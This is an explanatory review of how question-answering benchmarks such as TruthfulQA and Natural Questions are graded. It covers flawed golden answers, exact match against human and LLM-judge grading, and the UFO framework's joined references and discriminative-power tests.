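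The program removes the highest-scoring pair, retrains the classifier, recalculates the scores and repeats these steps until the AUC is 0.53 or lower. It then restores any removed pair that doesn't push the AUC back above the limit. The final 476 pairs make up TruthfulQA-476, on which the classifier's accuracy is 52.2% and its AUC is 0.528.

Pruning changed the ranking of models only slightly. The rankings of 14 open models on the full and pruned sets had a correlation of 0.915, compared with an average of 0.961 for random subsets of the same size. But pruning removed a much larger share of the questions on some subjects than on others. The pruned set keeps 78 of the 100 questions labelled "misconceptions", but only 6 of the 22 about superstitions and 1 of the 10 about politics. A lower score on TruthfulQA-476 could therefore reflect its different mix of subjects as well as the missing clues.

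The surface clues also matter when researchers use TruthfulQA as training data. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise true statements from the internal representations of nine language models. They tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs in which the false answers contained the negations and hedges, and the true answers were plain statements. The classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B was right on 26.7% of these pairs after training on the full benchmark and 45.0% after training on the pruned one. Five of the nine classifiers improved by a statistically significant amount. On another 131 pairs written without regard to style, none changed significantly.

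Reusing the older answer lists can bring back the original problem. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) audited its set of 150 TruthfulQA questions and found false options that had the same meaning. It replaced 10 questions and chose new false options for another seven.

### Missing and disputed golden answers

These shortcuts do not show that any golden answer is wrong. In the "Puff the Magic Dragon" question, the options about marijuana are a clue whether or not the official answer is correct. Audit-Prune removes pairs because of their style, without checking whether their labels are right. UFO later used only TruthfulQA's true answers, so it is affected by missing or mistaken true answers but not by clues in the multiple-choice options.

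To find those, someone has to check the answers against outside sources. Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, after noticing that models gave plausible answers not on the lists. They reviewed all 817 questions and updated 238 (29%) because correct answers were missing or existing ones were outdated. For "What are some cities that get more rainfall than Seattle?", they added Dallas and Chicago to a list that already included Miami, New Orleans and Boston.

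The 29% figure and the original estimate of 2–6% measure different things. The rainfall list was incomplete even if every city on it was correct. The validator in 2021 saw only one true answer per question, so they could not have found such omissions.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, found more serious problems among the questions that Llama-3.1-405B got wrong on MC1. They judged that the model could have been factually correct on more than 200 of them, about a quarter of the benchmark. This figure combines faulty golden answers with faulty scoring. MC1 selects the option that the model is most likely to produce, so a false option can be selected because its tone resembles the model's usual style. When Bang and colleagues let the model answer freely, some of its answers were more accurate than its MC1 choices.

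Other cases did involve the golden answers:

- **Disputed:** One golden answer states that there is no strong scientific evidence that kindergarten is crucial to children's development. Bang and colleagues cite research that disputes this.
- **Too literal:** For "What does 'WIKI' stand for?", the golden answer is that it does not stand for anything. Llama explained that the word comes from the Hawaiian "wikiwiki", which is correct and probably more useful.
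- **Different from the question:** One question asks where in Asia "weed" is legal, but the golden answer covers only recreational use. It also became outdated for a time, when Thailand relaxed its law.
- **Missing detail:** The golden answer to who said "Sometimes a cigar is just a cigar" is that nobody knows. Llama added that people often attribute it to Sigmund Freud, without solid evidence.

Some true-answer lists also include "I have no comment", which counts as truthful under the benchmark's definition. This causes problems for designers who reuse the lists as records of facts, because the phrase contains no fact to compare with a model's answer.

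## Deciding whether an answer matches the reference, 2021–2026

Strict matching against incomplete golden answers often marks correct answers wrong. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023), one model was asked what Beijing used to be called and answered "Jicheng", an ancient name for the city. It got no credit because the golden answer was "Peking". A longer list of golden answers would have helped, but no list can include every correct answer in every wording.

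The scores themselves don't reveal how often this happens. To find out, people have to grade the rejected answers again.

### Human re-grading in the EfficientQA competition

In EfficientQA, a competition at the 2020 NeurIPS machine learning conference, teams built question-answering systems, most of which had to fit within a storage limit. The organisers collected new test questions in the same way as for the open version of Natural Questions, with up to five golden answers each, and scored the systems by exact match. They then sent the leading systems' answers to human raters (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021, *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition*).

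Three raters judged each answer separately, in three steps:

1. Work out what the question means, using a web search if necessary.
2. Decide whether the question is ambiguous.
3. Label the answer "definitely correct" (right under the usual reading), "possibly correct" (right under some reading) or "definitely incorrect".

An answer counted as "definitely correct" if at least two raters chose that label. Raters were to imagine that someone could have asked the question at any time since the web began, so they could still label an outdated answer "possibly correct".

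| System | Storage limit | Exact match | Definitely correct | Definitely or possibly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedQA | None | 54.0% | 65.8% | 78.1% |
| FB Hybrid | None | 53.9% | 67.4% | 79.9% |
| UCLNLP-FB | 500 MiB | 33.4% | 39.4% | 47.4% |
| NAVER RDR | 500 MiB | 32.1% | 42.2% | 55.0% |

Overall, the raters found 13% of the non-matching answers definitely correct and another 17% possibly correct. The definitely correct share was higher for the best systems. FB Hybrid's score rose by 13.5 percentage points when raters judged the 46.1% of its answers that had failed exact match, so they accepted about 29% of those answers as definitely correct.

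Human grading also reversed the order of both pairs in the table. NAVER RDR scored below UCLNLP-FB under exact match but almost three points above it when people graded the answers. Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues warn that a lead of about one point or less under exact match may not hold under human grading.

The human grades were less certain for ambiguous questions. The question "who has the most superbowl rings" could refer to a player, a team or anyone including coaches. Two of the three raters labelled "Tom Brady" definitely correct, although two coaches have more rings. The three raters each gave a different label to "Pittsburgh Steelers", which is the right answer if the question means a team. The systems' overall ranking stayed the same on the 51.5% of questions that seemed unambiguous.

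### Re-grading answers from language models

The EfficientQA systems mostly gave answers of a few words, but large language models tend to answer in full sentences, which almost never match a short golden answer exactly.

Kamalloo and colleagues measured how missing golden answers affect models' scores, using 301 random questions from the open version of Natural Questions. Twelve models produced 1,490 different answers. Two authors judged each answer without knowing which model had written it or whether it was a golden answer, and could search the web. A third person decided the 202 answers on which they disagreed. The researchers then added every accepted answer to the golden answers and scored the models again.

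The table shows five of the 12 models. It also includes two automatic alternatives to exact match, BEM (a small model trained to compare answers) and InstructGPT used as an LLM judge. The last row shows how closely each method's ranking of all 12 models matched the human ranking, measured by Kendall's tau.

| Model | Exact match | BEM | InstructGPT as judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6% | 63.5% | 77.1% | 71.4% |
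| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9% | 59.5% | 67.8% | 75.8% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 64.5% | 68.4% | 73.1% |
| FiD-KD | 50.8% | 65.8% | 70.4% | 73.1% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 52.5% | 55.1% | 58.8% |
| Agreement with human ranking (tau) | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.75 | – |

Human grading raised a model's accuracy by 24 points on average. InstructGPT with 64 example questions and answers gained 42 points and rose from eleventh place to first. That gain is too large to be due to chance in a sample of 301 questions, though the model's lead over EMDR² could be. Without the examples, InstructGPT had come last, mainly because it had not been shown that answers should be short.

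People accepted 493 answers that had failed exact match. Kamalloo and colleagues sorted them by cause:

- **Different wording (50%):** The output was "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995", for example, and the golden answer was "1995".
- **Questions with many answers (21%):** The golden answers to a question about strict nature reserves in the Philippines listed only six places.
- **A different level of detail (15%):** One answer gave the year and the other the full date.
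- **A faulty question or golden answer (14%):** For the largest ethnic group in Mexico, the golden answer was "K'iche", but the researchers considered "Mestizos" correct.

*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) also found that five systems ranked differently under word matching than under human judgement. On Natural Questions, word matching marked 61.8% of GPT-4's answers and 65.4% of Bing Chat's as correct, whereas people judged about 80% of the two systems' answers correct.

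Strict matching can also affect how a system behaves in use. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, studied systems that answer only when they are confident enough. They used exact match to choose between ways of calculating that confidence, then had people grade 141 answers. Exact match had rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. It therefore favoured methods that were too cautious. With a required confidence of 80%, the chosen methods let through 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 than the models' own stated confidence did, and blocked only 7.8 more wrong ones. In a repeat with new questions, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

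### Adding aliases and patterns

The simplest remedy is to lengthen the list of golden answers. In *What's in a Name?*, Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021) added alternative names for people, places and things from Freebase, a database of linked facts. For Apple's chief executive, the golden answer was "Timothy Donald Cook", so a model that answered "Tim Cook" got no credit until they added the shorter name.

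On Natural Questions, this raised the average number of golden answers per question from 1.7 to 13.0, but the baseline model's exact-match score rose only from 34.9% to 36.4%. The gain was larger on TriviaQA, where the answers to the trivia questions are mostly names. The score there rose from 49.3% to 51.8% with Freebase's aliases, and to 54.1% with aliases that TriviaQA's creators had taken from Wikipedia. The researchers checked 50 newly accepted answers from each of three datasets and judged 47 to 50 from each correct.

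The small gain on Natural Questions makes sense given Kamalloo and colleagues' later finding that only 9.3% of their 493 mismatches involved different names for the same thing. A database of names can't supply a rephrased description or a missing list item.

Aliases can also be wrong for a particular question. One SQuAD question asks for Everton football club's nickname, and the golden answer is "the people's club". The aliases from Freebase include "Everton F. C.", which is another name for the club but doesn't answer the question.

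A designer can instead write the golden answer as a pattern that accepts several wordings. Kamalloo and colleagues tested this on 444 questions from CuratedTREC, an older benchmark. The patterns still understated accuracy by 9.9 points on average, but the resulting ranking of models matched the human ranking, except for the two versions of InstructGPT.

### Models trained to recognise equivalent answers

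BEM takes a question, a golden answer and an output, and predicts whether the output is equivalent to the golden answer. Bulian and colleagues trained it on human judgements they had collected of SQuAD answers. If a question has several golden answers, BEM compares the output with each one and accepts the output if it predicts that any of them is equivalent.

BEM accepted 276 of the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected, but it also accepted some false statements in InstructGPT's longer outputs. Human judges rejected 86 of the answers InstructGPT gave without examples, and 47 of these contained claims that the researchers could not trace to a source. BEM accepted 18 of those 47. Used as judges, InstructGPT accepted 30 and GPT-4 accepted nine. A long answer can be wrong even when it contains the right words, and BEM was trained on short answers.

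In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) trained a newer model, with 210 million parameters, on far more varied data that included about a million outputs from 36 language models. They compared it with a common procedure that finds the text after "Final answer:" and matches it to the reference by rule. On HotpotQA, the rules judged 75.6% of outputs correctly and the new model 90.8%. Gemma 3 12B, a general language model more than 50 times larger, reached 89.6%.

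Rule-based matching penalised some models much more than others. On multiple-choice tasks, it lowered Qwen3-32B's rank by almost 18 places out of 36. On reading tasks, it understated Gemma 3 27B's accuracy by 28.7 points, even though the model almost always followed the requested format.

The verdicts treated as correct in this study came from Nemotron, a larger language model that had seen the golden answers. People agreed with Nemotron on 97.5% of a sample of 3,212 judgements. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well the small model matches Nemotron's verdicts, and provide little information about outputs whose golden answer is wrong.

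### Grading with an LLM judge

An LLM judge needs no special training because its instructions give the rules for judging an answer. The judge in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) receives the golden answer and its aliases, and must treat each alias as a full answer. It accepts extra details that don't change or contradict the answer, but rejects an output that offers several possible answers without choosing one.

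Many short-answer benchmarks use three grades, following SimpleQA, a set of factual questions from OpenAI. Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025) use a version of this procedure in *KoSimpleQA*, which has 938 questions about Korean culture. The judge, GPT-4o, applies these rules:

1. If the output fully covers the golden answer and doesn't contradict it, the grade is "correct".
2. If the model openly declines or states that it doesn't know, the grade is "not attempted".
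3. Any other output is "incorrect". This includes vague replies and false claims that no record exists, which SimpleQA's original rules treated more leniently.

A program then calculates the share of attempted questions that the model answered correctly. The F-score is the harmonic mean of that share and the share of all questions answered correctly. The best model, HCX SEED-14B, answered 31.6% of all questions correctly and 62.3% incorrectly, and did not attempt the other 6.1%. It was right on 33.6% of the questions it attempted, for an F-score of 32.6%.

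The F-score gives little reward for declining to answer. If C is the share of correct answers and N the share not attempted, the score simplifies to 2C / (2 − N). Guessing raises the score whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current score. For HCX SEED-14B, a 17% chance would be enough.

Judges cost more to run than string matching, so some researchers use them only when necessary. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) checks search answers by exact match first and sends only the failures to GPT-5.6 Luna. This recovers correct answers that are worded differently from the golden answer, but an output that matches a wrong golden answer is accepted without reaching the judge.

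### Judges with and without a golden answer

Judges that see a golden answer usually agree well with people. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' memory, the judge's verdicts matched human labels on 92.67% of 300 answers. The annotators saw the same golden answers as the judge, so this figure shows that the judge compares answers much as people do, but it doesn't measure whether the golden answers were right.

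Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested what happens without that help. They collected 1,200 responses from six models to questions about mathematics, reasoning and finance. Three analysts with finance degrees graded each response, marking it incorrect if any part was wrong. The table shows how well three judges agreed with the analysts, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

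| Judge | No reference | The judge's own answer | Human-written golden answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o, on questions it had answered wrongly | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

The small Qwen model, given a human-written golden answer, agreed with the analysts better than GPT-4o did when relying on its own answer. The golden answer helped most on questions that the judge could not answer itself. The analysts had seen the human-written answers, which probably raised agreement in the last column. These are 2024 models, and a stronger judge would need help on fewer questions.

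A judge's own answer is a poor substitute for a reference answer because its mistakes carry over into the grades. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) had judges answer each question before grading. This helped when their answers were right, but when their answers were wrong, they graded less accurately and could penalise correct outputs for disagreeing.

Krumdick and colleagues found that golden answers from a language model worked about as well as human-written ones once people had confirmed they were correct. Checking was necessary because 15 of the 40 GPT-4 answers supplied with part of MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, were wrong or inconsistent.

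### Golden answers that contradict what the judge has learned

Krumdick and colleagues also edited the human-written answers to look similar but reach a wrong result. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, judge agreement with the analysts fell from 0.69 with the correct answers to 0.21 with the edited ones. Agreement was 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question. The judges mostly graded according to the wrong answers and rejected correct responses, though they occasionally detected the mistake and overrode the reference.

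Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found many cases of the opposite behaviour. They replaced golden answers with wrong ones of the same type, such as another person's name, and wrote two sentences, one agreeing with the original answer and one with the replacement. A judge that followed its instructions would accept whichever sentence agreed with the golden answer it was given. The table shows how often judges did so on the open version of Natural Questions and on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the replacement was a random answer from the same dataset.

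| Judge | Natural Questions: original | Natural Questions: replaced | SciQ: original | SciQ: replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.6% | 64.2% | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.5% | 69.7% | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 98.7% | 91.5% | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judges often rejected a sentence that plainly agreed with the replacement, probably because they relied on what they had learned in training. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement was an answer the judge itself treated as correct. The judges also had more trouble with stable, well-known facts than with fast-changing ones.

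Better instructions helped only partly. GPT-4o's accuracy on Natural Questions fell by 37.3 points with the standard instructions, 22.5 with more direct ones, and 40.3 when it was asked to reason step by step. The strongest judge tested, GPT-5, lost less than three points on any dataset, so this weakness may matter less with current models.

The two studies' results probably differ because they used different kinds of wrong answer. Krumdick and colleagues made small changes to long solutions of difficult problems, where a judge has little basis for overriding the reference. Many of Lee, Hwang and colleagues' random replacements were absurd, such as naming someone who had never played football as the best goalkeeper. Plausible replacements caused much smaller drops, such as 3.5 points instead of 33.4 for Llama 3.3 70B on Natural Questions. Judges therefore seem most likely to follow the wrong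 golden answers that are hardest for people to notice.

Whether a judge should overrule a golden answer depends on the test. Overruling helps when the golden answer is wrong, but does harm when the golden answer records a recent change or a document's version of events. It also makes scores harder to interpret, because the standard then varies with what each judge knows. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a judge was right on 29 of 30 answers. On the other, it ignored the golden answer and accepted an output that correctly answered a more obvious reading of the question.

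### Why a better judge cannot repair a wrong golden answer

An LLM judge with a golden answer decides whether a response agrees with it. If the golden answer for Australia's capital is wrongly given as "Sydney", a judge that follows it will reject "Canberra" and accept "Sydney" in any wording. A more capable judge compares the texts more accurately, so it returns these two wrong verdicts more consistently.

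The re-grading by Kamalloo and colleagues showed the same limit. As a judge, GPT-4 accepted 356 of the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected, mostly by recognising different wording or levels of detail. But when the golden answer was wrong or the question was ambiguous, the automatic methods did little better than exact match.

Feng and colleagues tested a 2026 judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 998 answers from the collection built for *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*. People labelled 400 of these answers by looking up the facts, without seeing the golden answers. The researchers estimate that about 30% of the answers originally labelled incorrect were factually correct, and that about 4% of those labelled correct were wrong.

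| Grading method | Average credit lost on correct answers | Average credit given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82.1% | 1.0% |
| Token F1 | 66.6% | 6.9% |
| BEM | 15.3% | 39.5% |
| LLM judge with golden answers | 19.8% | 2.7% |
| FactForm | 8.2% | 7.3% |

The LLM judge fixed most of exact match's errors but still gave correct answers only about four-fifths of the credit they deserved. In earlier tests on 624 answers, a similar judge was too strict 66 times and too lenient only five times, mostly because the golden answers were incomplete.

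FactForm, the researchers' own method, adds outside evidence. A language model writes search queries from the question alone, so that the output can't influence the results, then summarises the relevant Wikipedia passages in a short note. If the output matches a golden answer, it gets full credit unless the judge notices a serious factual error. If there is no match, the judge relies on the note, and uses its own knowledge only if the note doesn't settle the matter. FactForm recovers many correct answers missing from the list, but also accepts more wrong ones than the ordinary judge. It offers less protection when the output repeats a wrong golden answer, because it usually accepts matches.

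A designer can also keep judging outputs separate from checking the golden answers. In *VersionRAG*, Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) told their judge only to compare each output with the golden answer. Separately, two people checked 120 of the golden answers against the source documents and found two wrong and two only partly correct.

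## Joining answers and documents into one golden answer, 2024–2026

The grading methods described so far mostly check whether an output contains one short answer. A chatbot that explains a topic in several paragraphs also makes many statements that a short golden answer does not cover. Huang and colleagues tried to cover more of these statements in their 2024 UFO framework by combining the answers in older datasets with the documents supplied alongside them. They also tested which of these materials helped to distinguish between six language models.

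### Why long answers called for a longer reference

In an example from *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a model was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The golden answer was "1813", and the model replied with a 12-word sentence saying that Jane Austen wrote the novel and that it came out in 1813. The two share only one word, so the token F1 is 0.15. The paper counted a response as correct if its ROUGE score was at least 0.3, and responses of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below that. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) also found that ROUGE-L and BERTScore tend to fall as answers get longer.

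UFO's outputs were longer still. Its prompt gave each model a title and asked for "a comprehensive introduction" with enough verifiable facts, written from the model's own knowledge. Bing Chat's outputs averaged 88 to 288 tokens, depending on the dataset, while the other five models' averages ranged from 327 to 562.

A fuller G could both raise the scores of correct long answers and provide facts to check the rest of the output against.

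### How UFO built G for each dataset

Huang and colleagues used a different recipe for each question-answering dataset, depending on what it supplied.

| Dataset | Golden answer G | Dataset material that UFO's own pipeline could use |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | All the short answers, joined | None |
| HotpotQA | The short answer, then the reference documents | Documents |
| TruthfulQA | All the correct answers and the best answer | Human-written answers |
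| MS MARCO | The annotator's answer, then the selected documents | Both |
| CNN/Daily Mail and Multi-News | Not stated | Both |

In the HotpotQA recipe, "reference documents" could mean either the two gold paragraphs or all ten paragraphs that come with a question. If it means all ten, most of G is text that the question's writer never saw.

The news datasets have no questions, so ChatGPT wrote a title from each reference summary, and the tested models wrote about that title. The paper describes this step but not what served as G, which could have been the summary alone or the summary joined with the article. The choice would greatly affect the scores. A 400-word output could reach a token F1 of at most 0.23 against an average CNN/Daily Mail summary of 53 words, but up to 0.66 if G also included an average article of 766 words.

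The introduction to Huang and colleagues' published code does not describe G, though it offers 20 sample outputs for each dataset and model. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) presented a later version of the system at the AAAI conference in *Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models Using Multiple Plug-and-Play Fact Sources*. The paper's abstract does not mention G either. It lists human-written evidence, web search results and a language model's knowledge as sources, but has no separate category for reference documents.

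### Which metrics used the joined answer

Huang and colleagues built G for the metrics they compared UFO with. UFO's own pipeline keeps the human-written answers and the documents separate and searches them one after the other, instead of using G.

Six of the eight baseline metrics compare the output directly with G:

- BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L measure shared words.
- BERTScore compares the words' meanings.
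- BARTScore uses a language model to estimate how likely one text is given the other.
- QAGS and Q² generate questions and compare the answers that the two texts give.

The other two metrics, FActScore and FacTool, split the output into claims and check each one. FacTool uses a search engine. FActScore normally uses Wikipedia, but here the researchers gave it a collection of all the golden answers. They call both metrics "reference-free", although FActScore's verdicts in this experiment depended on those answers.

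### How the UFO pipeline checks an output

UFO used ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-1106) for all three steps of its pipeline:

1. **Extract the facts.** ChatGPT splits the output into claims and turns them into questions with short answers. It also writes keywords for the whole output.
2. **Look up each answer.** ChatGPT reads one passage at a time and either extracts an answer to the question or reports that there is none. If no passage in a source has an answer, it moves to the next source.
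3. **Compare the answers.** ChatGPT decides whether the output's answer and the source's answer are factually consistent. A consistent pair scores 1 and an inconsistent pair 0.

For an output with N extracted facts, the factuality score is the average:

s = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

The keywords help because a question may be vague on its own. In the paper's example, a model wrote about demand for vinyl records at an Oxfam charity shop. A search for what had increased demand for vinyl returned articles about global music trends, so the search needed keywords about the shop.

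Suppose an output states that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932. ChatGPT turns this into the question "When did the Sydney Harbour Bridge open?" and the answer "1932". The dataset's document covers only the bridge's designers, so ChatGPT finds no answer there and moves on to the search results. One page gives the date as 19 March 1932, which is consistent with the output, so the fact scores 1.

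The order of the sources matters because the first answer found settles the fact. If the document had wrongly given 1930, the fact would have scored 0 and the search results would have played no part. Huang and colleagues tested five orders:

- search results, then model knowledge
- human-written answers, then search results and model knowledge
- documents, then search results and model knowledge
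- human-written answers, documents, search results, model knowledge
- documents, human-written answers, search results, model knowledge

Model knowledge always came last, to limit the effect of ChatGPT's own errors.

The average gives every extracted fact the same weight. An output with five facts, one of them wrong, scores 0.8 whether the error is in the answer to the original question or in a minor detail. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) criticises factual precision metrics for this and adds a step that ranks claims by importance.

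The score also covers only the facts that ChatGPT extracts. LLaMA-7B's outputs for Natural Questions averaged 17.3 sentences, but ChatGPT extracted an average of only 4.9 facts from each. Some of the sentences it skipped may have contained nothing to check, but any errors in them would not lower the score.

### Measuring how well a metric separates models

Huang and colleagues took 200 items from each of the six datasets and collected 7,200 outputs from Bing Chat in its "precise" mode, ChatGPT, and two sizes each of LLaMA and Vicuna. They compared the metrics by discriminative power, which is how reliably a metric separates pairs of systems.

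The test works on one pair of models at a time. For each model, a program draws a random sample of its scores, with repeats allowed, and calculates the average. It then compares the difference between the two averages with a margin:

margin = f × (the larger average)

A difference below the margin is a tie. Otherwise, the model with the higher average wins. The program repeats this 1,000 times for every pair, and six models form 15 pairs. It then calculates two rates:

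- **Minority rate (MR):** for each pair, count the wins of the model that won less often. Add these counts and divide by the total number of comparisons.
- **Proportion of ties (PT):** divide the number of ties by the total number of comparisons.

Suppose model A wins 850 of the 1,000 comparisons with model B, B wins 50, and 100 are ties. For this pair, MR is 50/1,000 = 0.05 and PT is 100/1,000 = 0.10. A larger f turns some narrow wins into ties, so MR falls and PT rises. The researchers varied f from 0 to 0.20 in steps of 0.01 and plotted the two rates as a curve. A metric is more discriminative if its curve is closer to the corner where both rates are zero.

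As written, the procedure draws the two models' samples separately, even though both models wrote about the same 200 titles. Sakai's *Metrics, Statistics, Tests* describes a paired alternative for systems tested on the same items, which uses the difference between their scores on each item. Pairing removes variation caused by some items being harder than others, so separate samples probably make the models look harder to distinguish than they are. But all the metrics went through the same procedure, so this does not necessarily favour UFO.

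### Which sources helped

The effect of the older material varied by dataset.

| Dataset | What happened to UFO's discriminative power |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Human-written answers increased it substantially. |
| HotpotQA | Reference documents reduced it. |
| CNN/Daily Mail and Multi-News | It was highest with only search results and model knowledge. Summaries and articles both reduced it. |
| MS MARCO | Human-written answers and documents both increased it, and their order made little difference. |

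Natural Questions is missing because UFO treated it as having neither kind of material. The pipeline always used search results and model knowledge, even though the other metrics used the dataset's short answers as G.

Huang and colleagues explain the TruthfulQA result by the dataset's many confusing questions, for which the human-written answers are a better source than search results. For HotpotQA, they conclude that search results are better than the supplied documents because the search results give more detail about the people and things in a question. For news, they argue that the summaries and articles contain too few specific facts.

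However, a source with lower discriminative power may still be accurate, because two equally truthful models should receive equal scores. The HotpotQA result may also reflect the form of the task. The paragraphs contain enough for a short answer, but the tested models wrote introductions with about three to six extracted facts each, many of which may be missing from the paragraphs.

In a second experiment, the researchers added the web pages Bing Chat retrieved to the documents used to check Bing Chat's own outputs. This increased discriminative power on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA, but only slightly on CNN/Daily Mail and very little on MS MARCO. It also gave Bing Chat an advantage over the other five models, because if Bing Chat repeated a mistake from one of its pages, the pipeline could find the mistake there and count it as correct. Better separation of Bing Chat from the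 other models may therefore partly reflect this advantage.

### How a longer G hides a wrong answer

An invented example shows what appending documents does to an overlap score. A model writes a 100-token response that includes the correct two-token answer. One reference is just that answer. The other is a 150-token G made of the answer and a document, with which the response shares 40 tokens. With k shared tokens, token F1 simplifies to:

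F1 = 2k / (output length + reference length)

Now replace the two correct tokens with a wrong answer and leave the rest of the response unchanged.

| Reference | Response | Shared tokens | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-token answer | Correct answer | 2 | 0.039 |
| Two-token answer | Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| 150-token G | Correct answer | 40 | 0.320 |
| 150-token G | Wrong answer | 38 | 0.304 |
| 150-token G | Correct answer, less of the document's wording | 30 | 0.240 |

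Against the short reference, a correct response scores very low, but the score falls to zero when the answer is wrong. Against the longer G, the correct response scores much higher, but a wrong answer lowers the score by only 0.016, or 5%. Rephrasing any two other shared words would lower the score by the same amount. In the last row, a correct response that shares fewer of the document's words scores well below the wrong one.

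The penalty for two wrong tokens is 4 / (output length + reference length), so it shrinks as documents get longer. If G also contained a full news article and had 819 tokens, the penalty would be 0.004.

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, had already criticised overlap metrics for weighting all parts of a text equally. A few words often carry most of the meaning, so high overlap elsewhere can hide a small factual error. As an alternative, the paper introduced QAGS, which is one of the baseline metrics in UFO's tests.

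Even a full-length golden answer has a similar problem. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) tested ROUGE-L on ELI5, a set of open-ended questions with answers from Reddit users. Trivial baselines scored almost as well as strong upper bounds, such as one human answer scored against the others. The paper concludes that ROUGE-L can't distinguish valid from invalid answers well enough to evaluate long-form question answering.

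Metrics that compare meanings may not solve this. *REBEAL* (2026), a study of translation metrics, swapped names and other entities in reference translations. BERTScore scored the corrupted references higher than the clean ones at every length, in all three language pairs. Translation is a different task, and the errors were in the references, but the result suggests BERTScore may also miss a wrong name in a long answer.

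### When extra documents are useful

Documents are more useful when a program looks up individual claims in them. FActScore can check a claim such as "the bridge opened in 1930" against a passage that gives the date as 1932, and the verdict doesn't depend on how many other words the output shares with the passage. QAGS and Q² also need a reference with enough content to answer their questions, and a two-token answer leaves most of those questions unanswerable. Huang and colleagues found that these two metrics distinguished poorly between the models on every dataset, and attributed this to the metrics' dependence on the quality of the golden answer.

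Metrics that test whether a text is consistent with a source can also become less accurate when the source is long. In *TRUE* (2022), the three best metrics were all less accurate on sources longer than 200 tokens, including one designed to handle long texts better. An average CNN/Daily Mail article is several times that length.

Even a longer document doesn't contain every true statement about a subject. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), which uses Wikipedia pages as its gold documents, acknowledges that a model can make correct claims that the page does not support. If FActScore's collection contains only the golden answers, such claims count against the model. UFO's pipeline partly addresses this because it can move on to search results when the earlier sources have no answer.

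### Alternatives that become requirements

The Natural Questions recipe joins all the short answers to a question, but many of them are the same answer in different words. For the question about where blood goes after it leaves the right ventricle, the annotators' answers included "to the lungs", "the lungs" and "lungs". If a benchmark compares an output with each answer separately and keeps the best score, the output "lungs" has an F1 of 1. Joining the three answers and removing "the" gives "to lungs lungs lungs". The output "lungs" now matches only one of the four tokens, so its F1 falls to 0.4, and a model could match the reference fully only by repeating "lungs" three times.

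Once the acceptable answers are joined into one golden answer, G, an output must cover all of them to get full credit, where matching one used to be enough. This also affects ambiguous questions. If G contains the sack totals of both American footballers called Clay Matthews, a correct response about only one of them is incomplete.

Sometimes a benchmark should require all the answers. *ASQA*, which asks for a paragraph that covers every reading of an ambiguous question, uses both rules. Two annotators wrote a paragraph for each test question, and the benchmark keeps the higher of the output's two ROUGE-L scores. It then runs a question-answering model on the output to see whether it can find the short answer to each reading. The final score combines the two results:

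DR = √(Disambig-F1 × ROUGE-L)

Disambig-F1 treats the different readings as joined by "and", since the score rises with each one the output answers correctly, while ROUGE-L treats the human paragraphs as joined by "or", since matching either one is enough. UFO's joined string does not mark which answers are alternative wordings and which belong to different readings.

### TruthfulQA without its false answers

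TruthfulQA scores an output by its similarity to the closest true answer minus its similarity to the closest false one. UFO's G contains only the true answers, so UFO doesn't penalise an output for resembling a common myth.

Suppose G is the single true answer "Walt Disney's body was cremated after his death". The false output "Walt Disney's body is frozen" shares three words with G and has a token F1 of 0.46. The true output "He was cremated" scores lower, at 0.36, because it shares only two. If the score also subtracted the F1 against a known false answer, "Walt Disney's body is frozen", the false output would match that answer exactly and score 0.46 − 1 = −0.54. The true output would still score 0.36 because it shares no words with the false answer.

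This weakness affects the metrics that compare an output with G. UFO's own pipeline would instead turn the false output into a question and answer, search the true answers for what happened to Disney's body, and probably find "frozen" inconsistent with "cremated". The substantial improvement on TruthfulQA came from this separate use of the answers, so it provides little evidence about the joined G.

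### Titles that don't identify the news event

In ordinary summarisation, the model is given the article. UFO gave the tested models only a title and asked them to write from memory, so the task tested world knowledge. The summaries and articles used for checking still described one particular event.

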